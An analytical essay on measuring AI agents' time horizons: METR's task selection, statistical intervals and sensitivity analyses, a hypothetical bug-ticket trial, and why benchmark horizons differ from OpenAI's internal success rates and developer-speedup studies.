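The 12 and 38 hours are not directly comparable, because the WeirdML figure uses estimated human times. If those estimates are all about three times too long, the difference disappears. METR's own estimates for single tasks are often off by that much, though here all the estimates would have to be off in the same direction. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is better at WeirdML's problems than at ordinary software tasks.

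In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen than on software and reasoning tasks. Bad estimates of task length alone cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. A programmer can click through a settings menu with little thought, but the models of the time, which were much better at text than at images, often got lost.

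A time horizon may be meaningless in some domains. METR found that the time humans take correlated only weakly with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and questioned whether the measure was sound there. Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time only weakly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

When task length is only weakly related to an agent's success, a small improvement or a few lucky runs can greatly lengthen its time horizon. If the agent's odds of success improve by 10 per cent at every length, its horizon is multiplied by 1.1^(1/*b*), where *b* is the steepness of the curve relating success to task length. The horizon grows by 13 per cent if the steepness is 0.8, but by 159 per cent if it is 0.1, which describes a domain where length hardly matters. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that in some fields, such as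 robotics, another property may be a better measure than time.

In domains where human time poorly predicts how hard a task is for agents, researchers can still rank agents by estimating their abilities and the tasks' difficulties from results, as BRIDGE does. However, they can't convert those estimates into hours of human work.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks chosen because no program can score them. These tasks are relevant to whether AI could automate AI research, since much of that research consists of deciding what is worth doing.

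In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did this worse than people did.

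Models have kept improving at design despite the first result. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". METR's bar is evidently lower than real usefulness. The LessWrong post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how a strict standard can hide gradual gains. If a user rejects every experiment a model proposes, each generation seems as useless as the last, even when each comes closer to being acceptable. Once models cross the threshold, they seem to have acquired the ability suddenly. A scale with several grades below "useful" avoids this problem, although people must then agree on the grades.

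The design task also lacks a human comparison like the one in METR's review of patches. Newsroom America reports no grades for designs by people and doesn't say whether the graders knew a model had written the designs. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and they might call most outsiders' proposals useless too. The task with philosophical arguments does have a human comparison, but scoring an argument is quite different from choosing a research direction.

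Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Measuring a time horizon for them would require many tasks, timed human attempts and graders who agree with one another, each of which costs more than running a test program.

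### When one number is enough

A single time horizon is good enough for tracking progress on a fixed suite. METR's figures closely match directly estimated abilities, which suggests that other ways of summarising the same results would rank the models in nearly the same order and show a similar trend. A single horizon also works for a large backlog of tasks like those in the suite, if it doesn't matter which ones are left undone.

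Choosing work for an agent requires a profile of its abilities, and the evidence suggests that this profile should group tasks by more than subject and length. Two database jobs that would each take a newcomer a day can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent if one comes with a complete set of tests and the other begins with finding out what the customer wants. A useful profile would therefore also show whether a task has a precise specification and whether the agent can check its own work or has to wait for someone's opinion.

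When no profile exists, a trial run is a simple substitute. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the group of tasks where its results vary, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task chosen at random from all three groups. After one success, its chance of succeeding again on the same task rises to about 83 per cent. A trial run helps most with recurring work, such as a monthly data conversion, where next month's task is nearly the same as this month's. It helps less if the next task only looks similar.

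People who assess risks also need to know an agent's time horizon on particular kinds of task, not just its average. If an agent can work for weeks finding software vulnerabilities but is poor at stealth and at anticipating defenders, its average horizon understates the risk that it will discover new flaws and overstates the risk that it will carry out a long covert operation.

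## Choosing the tasks and analysing the results

An ability profile covers only the tasks testers choose. Their choice can decide whether agents or programmers do better, often without the testers noticing. Even a fair choice usually includes too few tasks of any one kind to show much about that kind of work.

### How the choice of tasks can settle the result

Benchmark designers often keep only problems that current models fail. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A model's low score on such a test is partly a result of this filtering, which doesn't lower people's scores.

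The filter can even make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an agent always solves 200 of 600 tasks, never solves another 200 and has an even chance of solving each of the rest. Designers run it once and keep only the 300 or so tasks it fails, including about 100 that it failed by chance. Its score on these tasks is therefore zero. If the designers run the same agent again, it will solve about 50 of the 300, or 17 per cent.

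METR took some care to avoid this. Its staff wrote all 71 drafts of the shortest tasks before running any model on them, and most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible. But Kwa and colleagues admit that their list of messiness factors has a similar bias, because they chose factors they expected to be hard for the models of the time. The list may therefore be worse at predicting the failures of much older or newer models.

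Choosing only tasks that a program can grade probably favours the agents. The commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that mechanical grading selects clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. SWE-bench kept only about 2.5 per cent of the pull requests its designers collected, partly because each one had to come with suitable tests. METR's six repository issues were not filtered this way, and o1 scored zero on four of them, but six issues are too few to measure the bias. Testers could estimate it by having people grade a small random sample of the tasks they would otherwise exclude.

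Dropping tasks that no human finished hides what agents can do and people can't. Suppose three programmers try each of 100 tasks, and 80 of the tasks are finished by at least one of them. An agent completes 60 of those 80 and ten of the other 20. If the testers drop the 20, the programmers as a group automatically score 100 per cent, and the agent's ten successes on the dropped tasks aren't counted.

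Some tasks that programmers fail to finish are broken and should be removed. METR checked that its tasks were possible by having someone, often a staff member, complete each one at least once. It left many of these attempts out of the human baseline. Testers who do the same can keep a hard task even if every programmer in the baseline fails it.

### Random and stratified samples

A random sample of real work, such as every twentieth ticket from a team's past year, has roughly the same mix of tasks as the work as a whole, so the agent's success rate on the sample estimates the share of the work it can do. But the sample will contain few rare tasks. If a tenth of the tickets take more than a day, a random sample of 60 will contain only about six of these longer tickets.

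To draw a *stratified sample*, testers divide the work into groups, called strata, by kind of task and how long it takes a human, and pick a set number of tasks at random from each. This gives them enough long tasks to study. To estimate the agent's success rate on all the work, they multiply its rate in each stratum by that stratum's share of the work and add up the results.

The tasks in METR's suite vary widely in length, which is useful for fitting a success curve, but they do not come from any defined body of work. METR acknowledges that it expanded the suite without rigid selection criteria, and says this showed how important it is to define which tasks it wants to measure.

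Even when the tasks are fixed, an agent's success rate depends on how they are weighted. Nguyen and Fithian compare three schemes: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family of related tasks, and METR's square-root weights, which are a compromise between the two. Suppose an agent solves all 16 tasks in one family and fails four others, each in its own family. Its success rate is 80 per cent by task, 20 per cent by family and 50 per cent under the compromise. The correct figure depends on the mix of work the agent will be given in future.

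### What five tasks can establish

Suppose an agent completes three of five tasks, or 60 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of some kind of work, the Wilson interval gives a range for the agent's true success rate on that work:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tasks and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For three successes in five, the interval runs from about 23 to 88 per cent, so the agent might usually fail at this work or nearly always succeed. For 60 successes in 100, it runs from 50 to 69 per cent. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would put the upper end for five tasks at an impossible 103 per cent.

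Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but many test suites contain families of similar tasks. If an agent can make a 3×3 crossword, it is more likely to be able to make a 5×5 one. For equal families of *m* tasks, with a correlation of *r* between results within a family, *n* tasks carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) *r*)

independent ones. With 100 tasks in 20 families of five and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100/3, or about 33. The interval for a 60 per cent success rate then widens to about 43 to 75 per cent. Writing more tasks for the same families would hardly help, because 20 families with this correlation can never be worth more than 40 independent tasks.

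*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the data to estimate the effect of correlations between related questions. A standard error is the typical error of an average, and a 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the ordinary one, so the average score was about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions.

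### Why repeated runs do not replace tasks

Running an agent again on the same task costs much less than writing a new task and timing people on it. But extra runs reduce only one of the two sources of error in the average. If *V* is the variance between tasks in the agent's true chance of success, *U* is the average variance between runs at the same task and *K* is the number of runs per task, then Miller's formula for the squared standard error is

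(*V* + *U*/*K*) / *n*

More runs shrink *U*/*K* but leave *V* untouched. Take the imaginary agent again, which always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest. For this agent *V* is 1/6 and *U* is 1/12, which gives these margins of error:

| Design | Total runs | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | ±9.8 |
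| 100 tasks, 8 runs each | 800 | ±8.2 |
| 100 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | ±8.0 |
| 800 tasks, 1 run each | 800 | ±3.5 |

Treating the 800 runs on 100 tasks as independent results would understate the margin of error, giving ±3.5 points instead of ±8.2. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) avoids this mistake in a trial with five tasks and three runs per task by combining each task's runs into one score, which leaves five observations.

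Repeated runs are more useful when the aim is only to find out which of two agents does better on a fixed set of tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. A published improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point improvement on this benchmark takes about nine runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. Detecting half the difference takes four times as many runs because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

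### METR's three-level bootstrap

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve, so no simple formula gives its interval. METR uses a *bootstrap*, which imitates the drawing of new samples by redrawing from the data it already has. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families, and METR resamples them in three steps:

1. It draws 79 families at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families appear several times, and on average about 37 per cent do not appear at all.
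2. Within each family it has drawn, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. Within each of those tasks, it draws from the agent's runs.

METR then fits the curve to the new data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times for the trend in their 2025 paper. The interval is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. Resampling only the runs would make the interval far too narrow, because every resample would contain the same tasks.

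The intervals for strong agents are wide because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If those five belong to separate families, a typical resample might contain from one to ten copies of them, which can greatly change the upper part of the curve. Suppose an agent completes three of the five and its success curve is about as steep as Claude Opus 4.6's, at 0.6. If each task took exactly 16 hours and there were no other data, the Wilson interval for its success rate, 23 to 88 per cent, would put its 50 per cent horizon between about 2 and 460 hours. Results on shorter tasks narrow this considerably, but the interval for Opus 4.6 still runs from about 5 to 66 hours.

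METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, which Becker remembered as about 14.5 hours, to about 8 or 20 hours. Including more long tasks reduces this uncertainty. When METR added them for Time Horizon 1.1, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

METR's bootstrap redraws tasks only from the suite, so it cannot represent kinds of work that the suite lacks. It also treats the human times as exact.

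### Why the trend is surer than the level

Time Horizon 1.1 gives an interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes for Opus 4.5's horizon, a ratio of more than 4. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, a ratio of only 1.5. It is narrower because all the models attempt largely the same tasks. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easier for agents than other tasks of the same length, every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratios between the horizons would change much less.

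Long-range forecasts also depend more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, which is about eight doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, the trend would reach a month in about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching a month would take one more doubling, which adds 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

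Errors in the choice of tasks, like errors in the human times, cancel only if they affect weak and strong models alike. The long tasks largely determine the horizons of the strongest models but have little effect on GPT-4's, so a mistake in those tasks can still distort the trend. Changing the suite shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about a fifth, which suggests that the trend is sensitive to the choice of tasks. The new figure is just inside the original interval, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. METR notes that the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and the new suite kept most of the old ones.

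### How much the modelling assumptions matter

In March 2026, METR tested how much its estimates depend on choices that another analyst might reasonably have made differently. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive model because it was closest to the limit of the suite. These are the main effects on 50 per cent horizons:

| Change to the analysis | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use another plausible success curve | Recent models fall by up to 35% |
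| Leave out tasks with public solutions | Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min, while most models change by 5–10% or less |
| Cap all human times at 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10–15% |
| Correct for errors in human times | Opus 4.6 falls by 36%, to 7 h 38 min |
| Drop the family weights, or drop the shortest tasks | Changes of less than 10% |

The effect of leaving out the public tasks comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench problems. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50 per cent of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks that the model is simply good at optimisation problems and that the result shows how much a few tasks can matter.

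Errors in the human times tend to lengthen a strong model's horizon because the longest recorded times are more likely than others to be overestimates. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero error. The method is rough, and METR thinks the true correction for the strongest models could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

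When METR combined this correction with the removal of public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of its published interval. Most of METR's tests lowered the horizons of recent models, so the true figure for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be below 12 hours than the symmetrical-looking range on a graph suggests. But METR did not test counting failed human attempts, which would raise the horizons. METR still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices.

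### A trial with bug tickets

A software team that wants to know which of its bug tickets an agent could take over needs a much smaller study than METR's, but it faces the same problems. The following design and its results are hypothetical.

The team runs the trial for six months on new tickets, so neither the agent nor the programmers can have seen the fixes. Before anyone starts work on a ticket, a maintainer notes whether the report is clear, meaning it explains how to reproduce the fault and what should happen instead. She also notes whether she expects the fix to take a maintainer more than an hour. These two judgements divide the tickets into four strata, and the team selects 30 tickets at random from each. It keeps tickets that nobody manages to fix, but uses only one ticket for each underlying fault.

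The team chose 30 tickets per stratum to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between the agent and the maintainers. If the difference on individual tickets has a standard deviation of 0.4, this takes about (2.8 × 0.4 / 0.2)², or 31 tickets. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take four times as many.

A maintainer fixes each ticket as part of her normal work, at no extra labour cost. A newcomer hired on contract also fixes it, working from a copy of the code as it was when the ticket arrived. Each newcomer gets at most five tickets, because by the twentieth she would know the code too well to count as a newcomer. The 120 tickets therefore require 24 newcomers, who cost $28,800 at three hours per ticket and $80 an hour.

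The agent makes three attempts at each ticket from the same copy of the code, with a budget the team sets in advance and no human help.

Each ticket has five fixes, making 600 in total. A maintainer who has not seen the team's own fix reviews all five in random order, without the authors' names, and decides whether she would merge each one. The fix written by a maintainer is the first version submitted, before any feedback. There is good reason to use maintainers as reviewers, since METR's maintainers gave the repository issues scores that correlated with one another at 88 to 91 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for contractors. At METR's average of 3.5 minutes per review, the work would take 35 hours.

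For each ticket, the team calculates the share of the agent's three fixes that are mergeable and subtracts the maintainer's result, which is 1 if the maintainer's fix is mergeable and 0 if not. It then calculates the average of these differences and the standard error of that average. This *paired* analysis is more precise than comparing two separate averages if the agent and the maintainers tend to fail on the same tickets, because the subtraction removes some of the variation caused by ticket difficulty.

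Pairing can detect a difference even when the intervals overlap almost completely, as it did when METR changed its testing software. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150). A paired test on the individual tasks found that o3 did significantly better with the old software.

The team's invented results are as follows, with the share of mergeable fixes for each group:

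| Type of ticket | Share of all tickets | Maintainers | Newcomers | Agent | Agent minus maintainers, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, short | 50% | 93% | 80% | 90% | −3 (−14 to +7) |
| Clear, long | 10% | 90% | 50% | 80% | −10 (−23 to +3) |
| Unclear, short | 30% | 90% | 70% | 30% | −60 (−76 to −44) |
| Unclear, long | 10% | 80% | 40% | 10% | −70 (−86 to −54) |
| All tickets, weighted by share | 100% | 91% | 70% | 63% | −28 (−35 to −20) |

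Without the weights, the agent's average would be about 53 per cent, because long tickets make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the real work.

A manager who reads only the bottom row would hire a contractor instead of using the agent, because the agent does much worse than the maintainers and somewhat worse than the newcomers. The interval is fairly narrow, so a larger sample would only make her more confident in this decision.

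The rows above it lead to a different decision. Clear tickets make up 60 per cent of the work, and the agent produces a mergeable fix for 88 per cent of them. Out of 1,000 tickets, the team could give the agent the 600 clear ones and expect about 530 good fixes. The maintainers would then have 470 tickets to fix instead of 1,000, made up of the other 70 clear ones and the 400 unclear ones, but they would also have to review the agent's work. Giving the agent the unclear tickets as well would add only 100 good fixes, and 300 bad ones that somebody would have to read and reject.

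The result is less certain for long, clear tickets than for short ones, since the agent could be up to 23 points worse than the maintainers. The team might begin with the short tickets and collect more data on the long ones. The newcomers produced mergeable fixes for only half of the long, clear tickets, so a contractor would be a poor substitute for the agent on these tickets, although the contractor looks like the better choice in the bottom row.

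Comparing the agent with two groups in four strata takes eight tests. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent level would be about 34 per cent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, corrects for every test the analyst runs, including any left out of the report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the strongest of the eight results to pass at 0.625 per cent (5/8), the next at about 0.714 per cent (5/7), and so on until one fails. For an analysis of all three groups together, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method beyond two-way comparisons.

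## How test results compare with everyday software work

A team can test agents on its own tickets, as in the hypothetical trial, or review the work its staff have already given to agents. OpenAI has done such a review with its researchers' work. The agents' success rates look much worse than METR's time horizons would suggest, and critics of the METR graph have been quick to cite the difference.

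### OpenAI's data on its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, published in September, describes how the company first measured this. The tasks are whatever researchers asked their coding agents to do, and "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier assessed whether each task succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. A task could count as a success even if the researcher had helped. Over six months, more than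 half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

The November rates count only success without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI had updated its method, so the two reports' figures don't form a single series. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they give agents.

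A shift toward harder tasks can hide an agent's progress. Suppose its success rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent on easy tasks and from 20 to 40 per cent on hard ones, while the share of easy tasks falls from 75 to 50 per cent. The overall rate is 65 per cent in both cases. People do seem to be giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. That figure includes requests whether or not the agent succeeded. At OpenAI, the overall success rate could also overstate progress, if researchers learned which tasks suit agents and stopped delegating the rest.

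The rates differ more between kinds of work than between the two lengths. The table combines figures from OpenAI, the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). They cover August to October, and the broader categories may include some of the narrower ones:

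| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

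Some of the spread may come from length, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment.

### Naam's nine and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts these data into time horizons and compares them with the well-known forecasts. He puts the 80 per cent horizon inside OpenAI at about 16 minutes, which is higher than the raw data would give because he allows for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. That chart covers only one period.

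Naam's benchmark figures are about nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, and six hours, 41 times as long as Google's. Both are estimates rather than METR measurements. They are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80 per cent horizon. An error of five points would therefore halve or double the gap. The longest 80 per cent horizon on the METR chart that Naam shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure, but it probably understates the gap because Mythos Preview is older than the models OpenAI's researchers were using by October.

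OpenAI's two rates for October allow a rough check. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the odds of success are 0.85 and 0.54. They fall by a factor of 1.58 when the length doubles, so the success curve has a steepness of 0.66. The same calculation for March gives a steeper curve:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
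| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since this calculation includes none of his adjustments. But it suggests that his number is about the right size, and that much of what makes it surprising is the 80 per cent standard. The same agents complete half of the tasks that take a person a little over two hours. The strict standard can't explain the gap, however, because Naam uses 80 per cent for both sides of his comparison.

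Naam also says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Whether the gap is growing matters more than its current size, because at METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, a fixed 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of less than two years. The 80 per cent horizon in the table hardly changes, which fits his claim. But the 50 per cent horizon grows 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every 150 days, not much slower than METR's trend.

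Two groups of tasks are too few to settle this. If the two October rates each shift by one percentage point in opposite directions, the 80 per cent horizon could be anywhere from 9 to 25 minutes, while the 50 per cent horizon stays between 2 and 2.4 hours. The March figures are even less reliable, because both horizons are shorter than any task in the two groups.

Richard Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites Naam's article as a sign that graphs of AI progress can mislead. Hanania was answering a critic who had told him that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench all show exponential growth, and that this points to very capable AI soon. Naam says the graphs may be accurate for the benchmarks and are wrong only when taken to represent real work. He estimates that the task lengths in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, are more than 100 times the real ones, but he grants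 that its forecasters had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

### What could account for the gap

OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people. METR timed people on most of its tasks, but not on most of the longest ones. If OpenAI's estimates were too low by a factor of 1.58, as the model's estimates were in METR's NanoGPT study, correcting them would cut the gap from 33-fold to 21-fold.

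Random errors in the time estimates also put some long tasks in the group for short ones and the reverse, which makes the success curve look flatter than it is. If the curve's true steepness were 1 instead of 0.66, and the 50 per cent horizon were unchanged, the 80 per cent horizon would be 33 minutes and the gap would halve. Bad estimates could therefore plausibly explain a factor of two or three. They could explain the whole gap only if a task rated at 16 minutes took a person nearly nine hours.

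METR made sure that somebody could complete each of its tasks, but nobody checks a researcher's request before the agent starts. Lee notes that at work it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and the goals may change along the way. This strongly affects an 80 per cent success standard, because if a fifth of requests are impossible to complete, an agent must succeed at all the others to reach 80 per cent at any task length. If 10 per cent of the requests behind the October rates were impossible, excluding them would raise the 80 per cent horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. If 20 per cent were impossible, the horizon would rise to 44 minutes.

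These corrections can't simply be subtracted from Naam's gap, because his 16 minutes already includes an allowance for such requests. How much ambiguity to remove is also debatable. A programmer who gets an unclear request asks what it means. If an agent does the same and the answer counts as an intervention, the agent loses credit for asking a sensible question. But an agent that guesses wrong instead of asking has failed at part of the job.

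In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the agent. At work, an impatient researcher may correct it after ten minutes, and the task then no longer counts as an autonomous success, even if the agent would have recovered. The effect could be very large. Suppose half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October involved some help. Agents completed 35 per cent of tasks of that length alone, so the total success rate, with and without help, would be 70 per cent. If none of the help had been necessary, the agents would have reached 70 per cent alone. If the success curve kept the same steepness, their 80 per cent horizon would then be about two and a half hours, and the gap would shrink to 3.5.

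That is the extreme case, since some of the interventions must have corrected runs that were going wrong. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI could estimate the effect of the interventions by having people not intervene in a random sample of tasks until the agent stops.

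METR's times are for people new to the codebase. If OpenAI's estimates are for a colleague who knows the code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take two hours on METR's scale. Naam accepts that experts may be up to ten times as fast as newcomers. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about 3-fold and leave a gap of about 4-fold at Google. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and ratios in that range would leave a gap of between 6.6-fold and 1.8-fold at OpenAI. If newcomers instead need a fixed 80 minutes more, the 16-minute task takes them 96 minutes and the gap is 5.5-fold. All of these gaps are much smaller than 33-fold, so familiarity with the code is probably the largest single part of the explanation.

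Converting the times changes only the time assigned to each task, however. Knowledge of the code also affects whether the agent succeeds, and METR designed its tasks to need little of it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The main barrier to using the agent well was that it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the project.

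If experts are five times as fast as newcomers, if the time estimates are too low by a factor of 1.58, and if early interventions halve the horizon, the corrections multiply to a factor of about 16. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to about twofold, and slightly larger corrections would eliminate it. But researchers presumably don't delegate some tasks they expect agents to fail, in which case the gap across all their work would be wider than on the tasks they delegated.

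Naam is right that METR's hours shouldn't be read as the amount of work an agent can take over from an experienced employee. His data support that point much better than they support the claim that METR has mismeasured agents' ability on its own kind of task. A direct test would time outside contractors on a random sample of OpenAI's requests and let agents attempt the same requests without interruption.

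None of the four explanations accounts for why agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks but 25 per cent of inference code tasks. They could do so only if, for example, users interrupted coding far more often than monitoring, or the time estimates were much less accurate for one than for the other. A simpler explanation is that agents' abilities differ between the two kinds of work, including their ability to cope with messiness.

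### METR's trials with developers

An agent that needs a hint to finish a task may still save a researcher hours. Testers measure that kind of help by comparing how long programmers take with and without AI.

In 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers as they worked on 246 tasks from projects they already contributed to. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, mainly Cursor. The tools increased completion times by 19 per cent, although the developers believed that AI had shortened them by 20 per cent.

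Robbes and colleagues list some possible reasons for the trial's result. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time cleaning up AI code. The agent also had limited abilities, and the developers worked with it interactively instead of leaving it to finish alone. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its result is now historical, and it did not measure what an agent could complete by itself.

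In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, 95 programmers wrote a web server. Those with GitHub's Copilot took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for those without it. An assistant can contribute much more to a small program written from scratch than to a change in a project the developer knows well.

METR repeated its trial with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (February 2026) says the new data, unlike those from the first trial, suggest a material speed-up, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the raw data suggest.

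For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI halves the time on four of them but makes no difference to the rest, her total falls from ten hours to eight, a saving of 20 per cent. If she keeps all four out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. If she keeps two out, it is one hour in eight, or 12.5 per cent. Adding participants would not correct this underestimate if they all chose their tasks in the same way.

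Many developers also now run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to do a task by hand. If she uses agents to start four such tasks together and finishes them all two hours later, each has taken twice as long, but she has done four hours' work in two. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were at some point running at least four agents at once. METR is looking at other ways to measure the speed-up, such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts.

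### Why neither measure gives the other

Two imaginary agents show how far apart autonomous completion and help to a programmer can be. Both work on jobs that take a programmer five hours:

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed alone | 0% | 60% |
| What the programmer does | Spends 1 hour correcting the draft | Spends 3 hours checking, then redoes the 40% that failed |
| Her average time per job | 1 hour | 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 hours |
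| Time saved | 80% | None |

An AI agent might never finish a task, yet its drafts could still make a programmer five times as fast, while another agent that finishes most tasks could save her no time. Someone who can't program would prefer the second agent because he couldn't correct the first one's drafts. To convert between completion rate and time saved, a tester would also need to know how long checking takes, how useful the failed attempts are and what the programmer does while the agent works.

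Even if an agent saves a lot of time on individual tasks, it may save only a modest share of the time spent on the whole job. If coding takes up 40 per cent of a programmer's week and an agent does all of it instantly, she can do at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as much work.

OpenAI's researchers evidently value their AI agents even though the agents often fail when left alone. When asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the researchers gave median answers of 40 per cent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. These are opinions, and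 the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 measured the pace of AI progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Newsroom America describes the published study as heavily redacted, so outsiders can't easily judge between the two explanations. Either way, the pace could double even with agents that, working alone, fail at about two thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks, because researchers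 can correct them, discard the failures and run several at once.
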